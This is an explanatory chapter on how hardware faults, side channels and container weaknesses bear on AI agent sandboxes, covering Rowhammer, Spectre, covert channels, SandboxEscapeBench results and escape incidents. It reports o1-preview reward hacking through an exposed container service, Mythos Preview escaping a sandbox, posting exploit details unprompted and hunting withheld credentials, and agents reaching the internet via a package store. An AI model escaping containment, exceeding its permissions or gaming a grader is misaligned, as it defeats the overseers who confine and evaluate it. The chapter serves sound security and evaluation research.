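Comparator's guarantee for a Lean proof depends on the operating system and the hardware, as does the security of every grader and sandbox. Rowhammer can change data in memory without writing to it, and timing side channels can let a program learn another program's secrets by measuring how long operations take. Programmers usually assume that neither can happen, but both can on ordinary hardware that has passed its maker's tests.

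### How reading memory can change it

A computer's main memory, called DRAM, stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell. In some cells a charge means 1, and in others it means 0. The charge slowly leaks away, so the machine has to refresh every cell, often every 64 milliseconds. The cells are arranged in rows. To read even one bit, the chip opens a whole row, copies its contents into a buffer and later closes the row.

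Opening and closing a row slightly disturbs the rows beside it, and their cells lose charge a little faster. Rowhammer occurs when the same row opens and closes so often between two refreshes that a cell in a neighbouring row loses enough charge for the chip to read the wrong value.

Yoongu Kim and colleagues published the discovery in 2014. Their later summary, *RowHammer* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2016), reports tests of 129 memory modules from three manufacturers. They found errors in 110 of them, including every module made in 2012 or 2013, and as many as 10 million errors in a 2-gigabyte module. The test program they ran on ordinary computers only read from memory, so it could not have written the wrong values itself. Each faulty cell changed in only one direction, which suggested that lost charge was the cause.

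The lowest number of row openings that caused an error was about 139,000 within one 64-millisecond refresh interval. The test equipment could open a row every 55 nanoseconds, or nearly 1.2 million times per interval. When the openings were more than 500 nanoseconds apart, fewer than 128,000 fit into the interval, and the errors disappeared.

An operating system keeps programs apart by giving each one its own regions of memory and refusing access to the rest. Rowhammer gets around this protection because a program can change another program's data while accessing only its own memory. Virtual machines, which are simulated computers sharing one real machine, can corrupt each other in the same way. Dullien's proof about the password server assumed an attacker who could flip any one bit, and rowhammer makes a weaker version of that attacker realistic.

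The errors are also predictable enough to exploit. More than 70% of the faulty cells failed in all ten repetitions of a test. Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, soon used such errors to take full control of a computer. Other researchers caused them from JavaScript, which web pages can run. Factory tests can easily miss the problem because most of the faulty cells are not the ones that leak fastest by themselves, and a complete test could take days or weeks.

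*HammerSim* (2026), a tool for simulating these faults, cites evidence that even harmless programs can cause bit flips by accident. This appears to be rare, but it means a flipped bit doesn't prove that anyone intended an attack.

### Refreshing the neighbours

The obvious remedy is to refresh memory more often. Kim and colleagues saw no errors with a refresh every 8 milliseconds or less, but refreshing eight times as often costs power and speed. They proposed refreshing rows at random instead. Whenever a row closes, the memory refreshes one of its two neighbours with a small probability p. The chance that a particular neighbour gets no refresh during N closings is

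(1 − p/2)^N.

With p = 0.001 and N = 139,000, this is about 6 × 10⁻³¹. Kim and colleagues measured an average slowdown of only 0.2%.

Newer chips are easier to disturb because their cells are smaller and closer together. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025), a study of graphics cards, cites thresholds of about 10,000 openings for DDR4 memory and 4,800 for a low-power type. At 4,800, the same p leaves a neighbour unrefreshed about 9% of the time. Restoring the original level of protection would take a p of about 0.029, which means about 29 times as many extra refreshes.

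*Retrospective* (Mutlu, 2023), written by one of Rowhammer's discoverers, says the industry has changed both its memory chips and their controllers. The most common defence is target row refresh, which *ARTA* (2026) describes as widely used in DDR4 and the newer DDR5. The chip tracks the rows that open most often and refreshes their neighbours. However, it can track only a limited number of rows, and researchers have repeatedly evaded this defence. *ρHammer* (2025) produced averages of 995 and 2,291 bit flips a minute on two recent generations of Intel processors, while an earlier method tested for comparison produced none.

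A more thorough approach is to count how many times each row is opened. The DDR5 standard has included optional counters for this since April 2024. When a count reaches a set limit, the chip signals the controller to pause so that it can refresh the rows at risk. Updating the counters takes time even when nobody is attacking, and *From Fleet to Lab* (2026) found an average slowdown of 8.4%. It proposes defences in the memory controller that add no overhead in normal use and could protect DDR5 modules that lack counters.

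Researchers disagree about how secure the counters are. *Loaded Dice* (2026) reports that recent designs give robust protection even if fewer than 100 openings can flip a bit. Herrmann, Draissi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks*, cite research that found counter-based protection still vulnerable. Both may be right, since the standard lets each manufacturer choose the limit. Manufacturers don't publish their choices, so buyers can't easily tell whether a particular module gives the protection that a secure design can.

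### Error correction and graphics cards

Another defence, error-correcting code or ECC, stores extra check bits with the data. The usual code allows only certain combinations of data and check bits, chosen so that any two of them differ in at least four places. Its response depends on how many bits flip:

- One flip leaves the stored word one step from the correct word and at least three from any other, so the hardware can repair it.
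- Two flips leave it two steps from the correct word and possibly from others, so the hardware detects an error but can't tell how to repair it.
- Three flips can leave it one step from a wrong word. The hardware then "repairs" the data to that wrong word and raises no alarm.

ECC therefore works well as long as flips are rare and scattered. For a time, this seemed true of graphics cards, where most AI models run. In *GPUHammer*, a team at the University of Toronto produced the first known rowhammer flips on a discrete graphics card. With ECC off, they tested four banks, or sections of memory, on each of three NVIDIA cards for 30 hours per bank. They saw eight flips on an A6000 and none on an A100 or an RTX 3080.

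The team gave several possible reasons for the two negative results. The other cards' memory may tolerate more openings, or the A100's defence may work differently. The A100 also has error correction inside its memory chips, which could repair single-bit flips before anyone sees them.

Even one bit flip can ruin an AI model. Many models store their weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers. Changing the exponent's highest bit from 0 to 1 typically multiplies a weight by 2¹⁶, so 0.01 becomes about 655. In the team's tests, such a flip reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to less than 0.5%. This was the worst result from 50 attempts per model, but eight attempts were usually enough to cause nearly as much damage. Flips in the mantissa, which stores a weight's digits, changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

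Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, flipped bits in a graphics card's page tables, which record where each program's data is and so keep programs apart. This let an ordinary program read and change the memory of every other program on the card, including secret keys and the weights of language models. From there, the team also gained full control of the host computer, despite a standard protection that limits which parts of the host's memory the card can reach. The attack worked even on a machine with a single user, so it matters for any sandbox that gives untrusted code access to a vulnerable card.

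Both studies assumed that ECC was off, and the team found two cloud providers that rented out such cards with ECC off by default. Turning it on reduces memory by about 6% and speed by up to 10%. NVIDIA recommended ECC as the main defence in 2025, and OSG (2026), which runs shared computing for researchers, notes in a security bulletin that ECC had prevented both attacks.

The next study, Lin, Qu and colleagues' *GPUThor* (2026), broke that defence. Its method disturbs the target rows far more intensely while still evading the memory's built-in protection. With ECC off, the number of flips rose enormously:

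| Study | Card | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer* | A6000 | 16 |
| *GPUBreach* | A6000 | 45 |
| *GPUThor* | A6000 | 114,488 |
| *GPUThor* | A5000 | 377,552 |
| *GPUThor* | A4500 | 75,024 |
| *GPUThor* | A4000 | 72,768 |

There were so many flips that some fell close enough together to defeat the error-correcting code (ECC). The team found 387 double flips and two triple flips across the banks they tested. They then switched on ECC on the A6000 and caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, each of which made the card unusable until a reset. They also gained full control of the host after about four days of preparation. The triple flips got through because ECC repaired the data wrongly, and some double flips worked because the card keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after it detects an error.

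The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says this takeover works on four card models with ECC on. The experiments support that claim for only one model, because the team rented the other three from a provider that did not let them switch on ECC. NVIDIA issued a new security notice in August 2026.

The team saw no flips on the cards it tested with other types of memory, or on newer cards with the same type. This is encouraging, but better methods may still produce flips on these cards. The A6000 looked barely vulnerable in the 2025 results, and a better method later produced over 7,000 times as many flips on the same model. Better defences for graphics cards include stronger error-correcting codes and row counters, but nobody has yet worked out how much most of them would slow the cards down.

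### Detecting attacks from outside

A sudden rise in corrected memory errors is one warning sign of a Rowhammer attack. But on NVIDIA's cards, the error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and a wrongly repaired triple bit flip doesn't register as an uncorrectable error. An attacker who controls the operating system can also alter its logs.

Herrmann and colleagues address the last problem with remote attestation, in which a second computer asks the first for evidence of its condition. Their system, HammerWatch, collects memory errors and warnings from row counters. A separate security chip combines each new measurement m with a running fingerprint h of all the earlier ones:

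h′ = H(h, m),

where H is a function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same result. The chip signs the latest fingerprint together with a fresh random number from the second computer, so an old answer is no use. An attacker who has taken over the machine can stop new measurements, but removing an old one would change the fingerprint. The second computer treats a missing answer as a sign of trouble.

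Herrmann and colleagues report that HammerWatch reliably distinguished attacks from normal use on 20,000 simulated memory patterns. Real machines may be harder to judge, since hardware faults and harmless programs also cause errors, and researchers haven't agreed on how many errors should count as an attack. HammerWatch cautiously treats any rowhammer-like activity that flips bits as a sign that the machine is compromised. It detects an attack only after it has happened, so it is meant to stop a compromised machine from reaching other machines.

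A simpler defense is to keep users' data in physically separate memory banks, which NVIDIA can do on some of its cards. This prevents the tampering between users described in *GPUHammer*, but it does not by itself stop a program that has a card to itself from attacking the host.

### Timing side channels

A side channel is information that a by-product of computing gives away, such as the time a computation takes, its power consumption or the radio waves it emits. Suppose a program checks a password of eight lower-case letters from left to right and stops at the first wrong letter. It only ever answers "right" or "wrong", so an attacker would seem to need up to

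26⁸ ≈ 209 billion guesses.

But if the first letter is wrong, the program stops after one comparison. If it is right, the program goes on to the second letter, which takes slightly longer. The attacker can try all 26 first letters, keep the one that takes longest and move on to the next position. This takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses.

Real measurements are noisy, but averaging reduces the noise. Suppose each comparison takes 10 nanoseconds and the measured time typically varies by 1,000 nanoseconds for unrelated reasons. The error of an average over n measurements is about 1,000/√n nanoseconds, so 250,000 measurements reduce it to 2 nanoseconds, small enough to reveal the 10-nanosecond difference. Measuring each of the 208 guesses that many times takes 52 million measurements, still about 4,000 times fewer than 209 billion.

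This is an observation leak. Two wrong passwords lead to the same official answer, but an attacker can tell them apart by timing the check. The fix is to compare all eight letters every time, so the number of comparisons no longer depends on the guess. Limiting the number of attempts would also help, but it wouldn't remove the leak.

Identical instructions can take different amounts of time because processors keep recently used data in a cache. On the RTX 3090 graphics card, fetching data takes about 100 nanoseconds from the shared cache and about 300 from main memory. Programs often share a cache, and when one loads new data, it can push out another's. The second program may then detect that its own data takes longer to fetch, which reveals something about what the first has been doing without either program reading the other's memory.

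*Spectre Attacks* (2018) showed that this kind of leak can reveal data that a program has no permission to read. When the next step depends on a result that isn't ready, a modern processor predicts the result and carries on. If the prediction was wrong, the processor throws away the extra work, but any data it loaded may remain in the cache.

A program may check whether a requested item is in a list before fetching it. The check is correct, and the program never returns anything from outside the list. But while the check is still running, the processor may already have fetched a secret from beyond the end of the list and used it to decide what to load next. The processor discards the result once the check fails, but the cache has changed in a way that depends on the secret, and timing can reveal the change.

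In a test, the researchers read all the memory of a target program they had written. They also showed that JavaScript code could get past a web browser's sandbox with this method.

Designers can't assume that a new processor is safe. *ProcReverser* (Lyu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that in 2018 the RISC-V Foundation, which oversaw an open processor standard, said that no RISC-V chip announced by then was susceptible to Spectre. Researchers have since demonstrated several Spectre attacks on commercial RISC-V chips. The paper advises testing the defences on each type of processor, since chips that run the same instructions can predict and work ahead in different ways.

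### Lampson's confinement problem

Spectre makes a program reveal data against its author's wishes. A sandbox may also have to contain a program that tries to send data out. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) describes how hard this is.

Lampson imagines a customer who gives confidential data to somebody else's program, called the service. The customer wants to be sure that the service can't pass the data to its owner. If the service gives wrong answers, the customer at least has the answers as evidence, but a leak generally leaves no sign. Lampson sorts the possible routes into three groups:

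- Storage channels, such as a file that the service writes and its owner later reads.
- Legitimate channels, such as the bill for the service, whose amount could encode a few bits of data.
- Covert channels, which nobody intended for communication at all. For example, the service could work harder at some moments than at others, and another program could watch the computer slow down.

Noise doesn't close a covert channel. Suppose the receiver reads each bit correctly only 51% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. Information theory gives the capacity of such a channel as

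C = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q),

where q is the error rate. For q = 0.49, this is about 0.00029 bits per signal. At 1,000 signals a second, a suitable code could still approach a rate of one 256-bit secret key every 15 minutes.

Total isolation would solve the problem, but Lampson considers it impractical because almost any useful program needs operating system services. The alternative is to list every channel and block each one, but Lampson doubts that there is a rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system. The system could hide a program's effect on the load by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity. This may be expensive, so a customer might prefer to accept a small leak and limit its rate.

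Steven Lipner replied in 1975. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, he thought that the storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little overhead, but that closing the covert channels would make systems unreasonably slow. One idea was to show each program a virtual clock that depends only on its own activity. Lipner was unsure whether this was possible, because users can also tell the time from outside the system.

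A covert channel differs from a side channel in having a deliberate sender. The password program accidentally leaks its secret through a side channel. If somebody had written it to pause in a pattern that spelled out the password, the same timing would be a covert channel. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes the typical sender as a Trojan horse, an untrusted program introduced by a malicious user, and the channel as a side effect of trusted software working properly. Careful programming can stop a trusted program from leaking by accident, but it can't be relied on in a program that leaks data deliberately. The builders of an agent's sandbox therefore have to control the shared hardware or the clock.

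### What AI systems have done with side channels

Work on hardware leaks used to require rare expertise. Three studies from 2026 tested how much of this work language models can do, each giving the models a different kind of human help.

*Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SCAgent, a system for finding side channels on iPhones. An ordinary app can ask the operating system for harmless-looking information, such as overall memory use, and the answers may reveal what the user is doing in other apps. In SCAgent, a language model reads the system's documentation and suggests possible leaks. A verifier then checks that each suggested leak fits the documentation, can be measured by an app without special permissions, and helps to tell activities apart. The researchers designed this process and seeded it with leaks from earlier studies.

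SCAgent found 39 previously unreported measurements. Using all its channels, it identified which of 100 apps was open with 98.1% accuracy and which of 100 websites the user was visiting with 96.7%. Without the channels from earlier iPhone studies, the figures were 95.0% and 90.1%. These figures measure how much information the channels leak, not how often the language model's suggestions were right. SCAgent worked only through the operating system and had no direct access to caches or other hardware, so its results provide little evidence about Spectre or rowhammer. The researchers reported the leaks to Apple in January 2026.

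In *uGen* (2026), Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues tested whether language models could write working demonstrations of two known attacks, a form of Spectre and one that observes a shared cache. They wanted to help defenders test their own machines. Without extra guidance, GPT-4o produced a working Spectre demonstration in two of ten runs, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Coder did not produce one in any run. None of the three models produced a working demonstration of the cache attack.

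The researchers then compared the failed programs with correct ones and had the models write guides to whatever they had got wrong. Human experts improved some of the guides, including five of the eight that GPT-4o needed for Spectre. With the guides, success rates on an AMD processor rose to 60–90% for Spectre and 70–80% for the cache attack. Each program cost about one to three dollars and took roughly four to seven minutes. A Spectre demonstration counted as a success if it recovered at least half of a secret the researchers had planted, which is much easier than stealing data from a system in normal use.

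A smaller comparison with Qwen3-Coder tested the effect of adding each kind of help. A single agent with measuring tools but no guides failed in all ten runs, and often attributed its failures to the machine's defences or to noise. Adding the guides raised the success rate to 50%, and adding a second agent to check the work raised it to 70%. With only ten runs per setup, the difference between 50% and 70% could easily be due to chance.

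Lyu and colleagues studied an earlier stage of the work, finding out how an undocumented processor behaves. Their system of five cooperating agents designed, ran and interpreted experiments to answer 26 questions about matters such as prediction and caches. The researchers could check the answers to 16 questions on one commercial chip and 20 on a simulated one, and the system was right in 81.3% and 83.0% of attempts respectively, compared with about 18% for a single agent without the system's evidence checks. On a second commercial chip, the system answered 23 of the 26 questions at least in part, but the researchers lacked a full set of reference answers for that chip.

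Much of the improvement came from dividing the work, and some from making the agents state in advance what results to expect under each possible answer. In one case without this rule, the system saw a timing difference and wrongly concluded that the simulated chip was fetching data before programs requested it. With the rule, it noticed that it had skipped a necessary measurement, went back and got the right answer. ProcReverser did not turn its findings into attacks.

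The models tested in *uGen* date from 2024 and 2025, so their low success rates without guidance probably understate what current models can do. The three studies can't show a trend, though, because they used different tasks and gave the models different kinds of help.

### Whether AI systems use hardware leaks unprompted

People chose the goal in all three studies, so the results concern capability, or whether a system can do something. None of the studies reports an AI system using a hardware leak on its own initiative to raise a score or leave a sandbox. The lack of such cases is weak evidence about propensity, or how often a system would do this without being told to, because none of the studies was designed to test it.

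Such behaviour is probably rare at present. An agent that can edit its evaluation script, as in Atinafu and Cohen's experiment, does not need to spend hours or days disturbing memory cells, though this reason weakens as designers close the easier routes. Rowhammer is also hard to discover by trial and error, because a program gains nothing until it has opened a row thousands of times within a few milliseconds. In this respect it resembles the version of the lander whose score went wrong only after three particular consecutive settings.

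Layzell's evolved radio shows that a search can exploit physical effects that its designers did not specify. That search tested circuits on real hardware and could improve them gradually, whereas an agent does not usually interact with a processor or memory chip in this way. But a language model may have learned about rowhammer and Spectre from published research, so it would not have to discover either by chance.

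Hardware leaks are also easy to overlook. A flipped bit can look like an ordinary fault, and a side channel may leave no trace in the logs. If an agent used such a leak, its developers might see only an unexplained high score or a crashed machine.

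## Containers and virtual machines

Developers usually run an agent's commands in a container or a virtual machine, either of which looks like a complete computer from the inside. The two differ in how much of the real machine they share with other programs, which affects how many flaws an agent would need to exploit to escape.

### What a container shares

An operating-system kernel creates a container by giving a group of programs its own view of the machine, with separate files, separate network connections and a list of running programs that includes only that group. The kernel also limits how much memory and processor time the group can use. It doesn't simulate a separate computer, so when a program in the container opens a file or sends a message, the request goes to the same kernel that serves everything else on the host, the machine the container runs on.

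Sharing the operating-system kernel makes containers light and quick to start, but a single flaw in it can be enough for an escape, because a program that takes control of the kernel also controls the separate views. Marchand and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which separate views and resource limits alone blocked about 22% of attacks that tried to gain extra privileges. Other kernel protections, such as filters on the requests a program can make, blocked about 68%.

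Operators can also weaken a container's isolation by mistake. They may give the container far more privileges than its programs need, let it change the host's settings, or leave it with access to the service that starts other containers. An agent can then escape even if the software has no flaws.

### What a virtual machine adds

A virtual machine has its own operating-system kernel, which runs on simulated hardware. A program called the hypervisor divides the real machine among the virtual machines and keeps them apart. An agent that takes over its virtual machine's kernel controls only a simulated computer, and it must exploit a second flaw to get past the hypervisor.

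*From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security, mentions memory errors in software that imitates a graphics card and a network card for virtual machines. One hypervisor often serves many customers, so a single escape can expose all of them.

According to Marchand and colleagues, the largest AI providers typically use small virtual machines or gVisor, a substitute operating-system kernel that stands between a program and the real one. Many open-source agents run in ordinary Docker containers, which are faster and work with more software.

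A container also reveals more about its host than a virtual machine does. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compared five products for running AI-written code. Programs in the container-based product could read ten details of the host. Two of the three products based on small virtual machines revealed none, and the third revealed only the processor's name, because of a default setting that operators can change. All of these are observation leaks, but the container's ten come from sharing an operating-system kernel with the host, so correcting one setting would not remove them.

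### A broken test in 2024

OpenAI's *o1 system card* (September 2024) describes an early case of an AI system getting round such a boundary. OpenAI was using capture-the-flag challenges to test a version of o1-preview that lacked its final safety training. In these security exercises, the solver proves success by finding hidden text called the flag.

In one challenge, the model had to break into software running in another container, but a bug in the test system had stopped that container from starting. While looking for the container on the network, the model found the host's container management service, which a misconfiguration had left reachable. The model briefly tried to repair the broken container. When that failed, it used the service to start a new copy that printed the flag.

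The grader checked only the flag, so the model scored without doing what the challenge was designed to test. OpenAI called this reward hacking. It was arguably also a sandbox escape, since the model controlled a service on the host that it should not have been able to reach. OpenAI said that the test system's security did not depend on the container or the virtual machine around it, and that the system stayed secure.

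OpenAI described the behaviour as benign and similar to ordinary troubleshooting, but also as an example of a model gathering more resources when its goal proved impossible. Both descriptions fit, since a human administrator might well have restarted the container too, though probably not to print the answer. Most of the solutions that o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini found in these tests were shortcuts that the contest organisers had not foreseen.

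The December edition of OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) reported no such reward hacking by the full o1 model on the cybersecurity tasks. Either a repaired test system or a change in the model could explain this.

### SandboxEscapeBench

The o1 case shows that an escape can happen, but not how often a model would manage one. Marchand and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built the benchmark SandboxEscapeBench to measure this.

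The 18 tasks each contain a known weakness that the researchers planted. Six tasks concern the operating-system kernel and its settings, eight concern the software that runs containers, and four concern the software that manages groups of containers. Some weaknesses are misconfigurations, and the others are software flaws that became public between 2016 and 2024. A security expert rated the tasks' difficulty from level 1, which should take a professional less than ten minutes, to level 5, which should take one to two hours.

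The container runs inside a virtual machine, and the flag is in the virtual machine's files. A model that reads the flag has escaped the container but is still inside the virtual machine and cannot reach the researchers' systems. The instructions tell the model that it is in a container and should escape, but they don't name the weakness. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model can escape and gives little information about whether it would try without being told to.

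Each model gets five runs per task, or 90 in total. Five runs are too few for a precise result on any single task. If a model succeeds in all n runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate starts at

n/(n + 3.84),

which is 57% for n = 5. Five failures are likewise compatible with a true rate of up to 43%. The totals over 90 runs are more reliable, with a margin of about ten percentage points either way.

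In the first results, from March 2026, GPT-5 escaped in 50% of runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Both escaped every time on levels 1 and 2, about 40% of the time on level 3, and never on levels 4 and 5. Smaller models did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, escaped in 18% of runs.

Marchand and colleagues give more than one success figure for Opus 4.5 because the figures measure different things. The 49% is 44 successes in 90 runs. Their current table includes only 84 runs, which makes the rate 52%. They also give 56%, which matches the share of tasks that Opus solved at least once, 10 of 18. The tenth solved task is at level 5, where the current table lists two successes in five runs. Opus solved that task through a flaw other than the planted one, which may be why the first results did not count it.

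The current version of the study adds newer models:

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 14% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 87% | 66% | 0% | 47% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% | 33% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 100% | 100% | 71% | 0% | 47% | 68% |
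| Claude Mythos Preview | 100% | 100% | 86% | 30% | 87% | 84% |

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once. It was the only model to solve any level 4 task, and it had much more difficulty with level 4 than with level 5. The time a human expert needs is therefore an unreliable guide to how difficult a task will be for a model. Careless rating probably doesn't explain the mismatch, because two other experts rated the tasks independently and broadly agreed with the original levels.

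### Compute, hints and willingness

Part of the newer models' improvement in the table may come from their larger token budget rather than greater ability. They could use up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) in each run, 40 times the limit of 2.5 million for the original nine models. In the first experiments, the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of percentage points. This trend holds only for the average over many tasks, and a model may fail a particular task at one budget and solve it at a slightly larger one.

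Attempts were also cheap, with many of the original runs costing about a dollar. Someone who wants an escape needs only one success. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that escapes only 20% of the time would have an 89% chance of escaping at least once in ten attempts.

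Marchand and colleagues repeated the tasks with hints that named the type of weakness or the specific flaw, to separate the difficulty of finding a weakness from that of using it. With hints, Opus 4.5 doubled its success rate on the hard tasks and needed far fewer tokens. GPT-5 worked faster at first but ended up with about the same success rate as without hints. At budgets below about 100,000 tokens, finding the weakness seems to be the main difficulty for both models. Above that, GPT-5 apparently had trouble using what it knew to escape.

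Some low scores reflect unwillingness as well as inability. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of runs, about half as often as the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. But GPT-5.2 also refused 3 of 18 tasks near the start, and gave up early in 92% of its failures. None of the original Claude models gave up before reaching the token limit. GPT-5.2 might have scored considerably higher if it had been willing to keep trying, so its result is weak evidence that it could not escape.

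### Unplanned routes and crashes

During the benchmark's development, models found four unintended routes to the flag. Two used default login details left in place by the virtual machine's software, and the other two used flaws in the operating-system kernel other than the ones under test. The researchers replaced the default login details, switched off a feature that one task did not need and removed a privilege from another task.

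Requiring the exact text of the flag only partly prevents reward hacking, contrary to what Marchand and colleagues say. The flag shows that a model escaped, but not that it used the weakness the task was supposed to test, so the researchers also had to read records of the successful runs. In a real system, an escape through a default password would be just as serious as one through a subtle flaw.

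Agents also broke the environments they were trying to escape. All 14 of Mythos Preview's failures involved a crash or other breakdown that left the environment unusable, typically about 16% of the way through the run. For each of the other newer models in the table, between 47% and 65% of failures involved such a breakdown. In 18 of the 75 cases the researchers identified, the whole virtual machine stopped responding, usually after an attack on its kernel.

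Mythos Preview's 84% may therefore understate what it could do with a fresh environment after each crash. But an attack that crashes the machine has still failed, and it would probably attract an operator's attention. The benchmark has no monitoring and does not require stealth, so it can't measure how often agents would escape unnoticed.

Marchand and colleagues also exclude escapes from virtual machines, attempts to persuade the human operators, and hardware side channels, which need special equipment and precise timing. Their results therefore provide little evidence about Rowhammer, Spectre or hypervisor flaws.

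### The Mythos Preview sandbox case

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it described a test in which an earlier version of the model escaped a secured sandbox. A simulated user had told the model to try to escape and send a message to the researcher in charge. The sandbox was meant to allow contact with only a few chosen services, but the model built a multi-step exploit and gained broad internet access. The researcher learned of this from an unexpected email.

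The model then posted details of the exploit, without being asked, on several hard-to-find but public websites to demonstrate its success.

Anthropic had asked for the escape, so the escape is evidence of capability. The posts are also some evidence of propensity, because the model took a risky extra step on its own initiative. The model's weights were on a separate, better-protected system. The model did not show that it could reach them or any of Anthropic's internal systems, so it could not have kept running independently of the company.

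Anthropic also saw earlier versions of Mythos Preview bypass restrictions during ordinary work. Operating systems let programs inspect some low-level information about other running programs. The model searched this information for login details, and in several cases it found some that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. Sometimes it continued after the software warned it not to work around an obstacle. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its users' tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goal. The company counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, including other kinds of reckless behaviour, and nearly all involved earlier versions.

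### What an agent can learn without leaving

An agent that can't escape a sandbox may still learn a lot about the world outside it. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on the institute's research platform and asked it to find out how and why they had deployed it. At first, the agent could reach outside networks only through internal services that connected it to language models.

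OpenClaw identified AISI from names in the network settings and security certificates. A username in the container's settings revealed a staff member's full name. The agent also worked out which cloud provider and hardware AISI was using, and how its platform handled requests to language models. A single request returned the names of more than a thousand models that AISI had trained for its experiments, and the agent used them to reconstruct the institute's research history.

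The researchers tried to close the gaps after each round, but the agent kept finding other ways to recover the same information. When they added a layer to hide AISI's addresses, the agent bypassed it and found the institute's name in a certificate.

This was an information leak, with no escape. A virtual machine with its own simulated hardware might have hidden some of the hardware details, but it would not have hidden the username or the list of models, which were in AISI's own settings and services.

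Such information can show an agent which parts of a system to attack. It can also reveal that the agent is in a test, and an agent that knows this may behave differently. AISI points out that removing every clue may not help, because an unusually empty environment also suggests a test. The researchers had asked the agent to investigate, so the experiment does not show how often agents look for such clues unprompted.

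### Do planted flaws exaggerate the risk?

SandboxEscapeBench guarantees that every container has a way out and tells the model to look for it. One could object that a well-run sandbox has no such opening, so a success rate of 84% greatly exaggerates the danger. The answer depends on three separate probabilities:

P(escape) = P(opening) × P(attempt, given an opening) × P(success, given both).

The benchmark guarantees that the sandbox has an opening, uses instructions to make it almost certain that the agent will try to use it, and measures how often the agent succeeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of real sandboxes have an opening and that an agent tries to use one 10% of the time. With Mythos Preview's 84% success rate, the chance of an escape is about 0.17%, or 1 in 600. The objection is therefore correct about what the 84% means, but a developer that ran a million such sandboxes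 could still expect about 1,700 escapes.

Good maintenance also appears to help. Every escape in the first round of SandboxEscapeBench used a known flaw or misconfiguration. In a test that Anthropic reported in April 2026, outside evaluators gave an early version of Mythos Preview a correctly configured sandbox with up-to-date software, and the model found no new way to escape. But the model's performance in these outside tests was still improving when it reached its token limit, so a higher limit might have changed the result.

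The first probability is harder to estimate. The planted weaknesses are realistic, and *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) uses one of them, a container flaw from 2024, as an example of what agent sandboxes inherit from the software they are built on. A patch exists for that flaw, but it protects only the operators who install it. Rashidi also found that researchers have almost never compared different isolation designs on a shared benchmark, so there is little basis for estimating how often each one fails.

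Many developers try to restrict agents with a simpler barrier, a list of forbidden commands. Rashidi cites a study in which a language model looked for ways around 1,709 such lists from GitHub. Between 69% and 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable, depending on the type of bypass. These lists are much weaker than containers, but the results show how often real restrictions fail to do what developers expect.

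Even specialists leave openings in test environments. Security researchers designed SandboxEscapeBench, but it still had four unplanned escape routes. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* treats one of them as a sign of how easily such gaps appear. In July 2026, the evaluation company Irregular told OpenAI that a misconfiguration had given models access to the public internet during a test. The models' instructions stated that they had no such access.

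An agent may also find a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview, working on its own, built attacks that turn limited access to a Linux machine into much greater control. Most containers rely on Linux, so such flaws could threaten them, although Anthropic does not present these attacks as container escapes. According to *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), the agents in the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face escaped through a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker.

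Marchand and colleagues consider a correctly configured, up-to-date container adequate for the models they first tested, but advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. Following this advice is safer for newer models, since operators can't be sure their configuration is correct. If the container runs inside a virtual machine, an agent needs more than a single flaw in the operating-system kernel to reach the host. The virtual machine offers much less protection if the agent can reach a vulnerable service over the network.

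## Shared services as a way out of a sandbox

Some tasks need software that isn't in the sandbox. An agent drawing a chart may need a charting package, which may depend on several others. Programmers normally download these from public registries on the internet. Developers who want to keep an agent offline can install packages in advance, but they may not know which ones it will need. They can instead run a package store, an internal service that fetches packages from the registries, keeps copies and passes them to the sandboxes.

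OpenAI did this for the sandboxes in which it trained and tested its models, using a store that ran JFrog's Artifactory software. In 2026, agents used the store to exchange messages and reach the internet, and some then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

### What "no internet" promises

A package store needs an internet connection to fetch packages it doesn't yet have from registries. A sandbox that uses the store therefore has no internet access only if it has no connection of its own and an agent can't make the store contact anything except the registries. An engineer can check the sandbox's own connection in its network settings, but what an agent can make the store contact depends on the store's code and on any other services the store can reach. If a sandbox can reach three services and each of those can reach four more, the claim that it has no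 internet access depends on all 15.

OpenAI meant most of its agents to work alone, but according to its technical report on the incident, it gave many sandboxes the same login details for the same store. Keeping the agents apart then depended on software that was not designed to do that.

### Notes in the store

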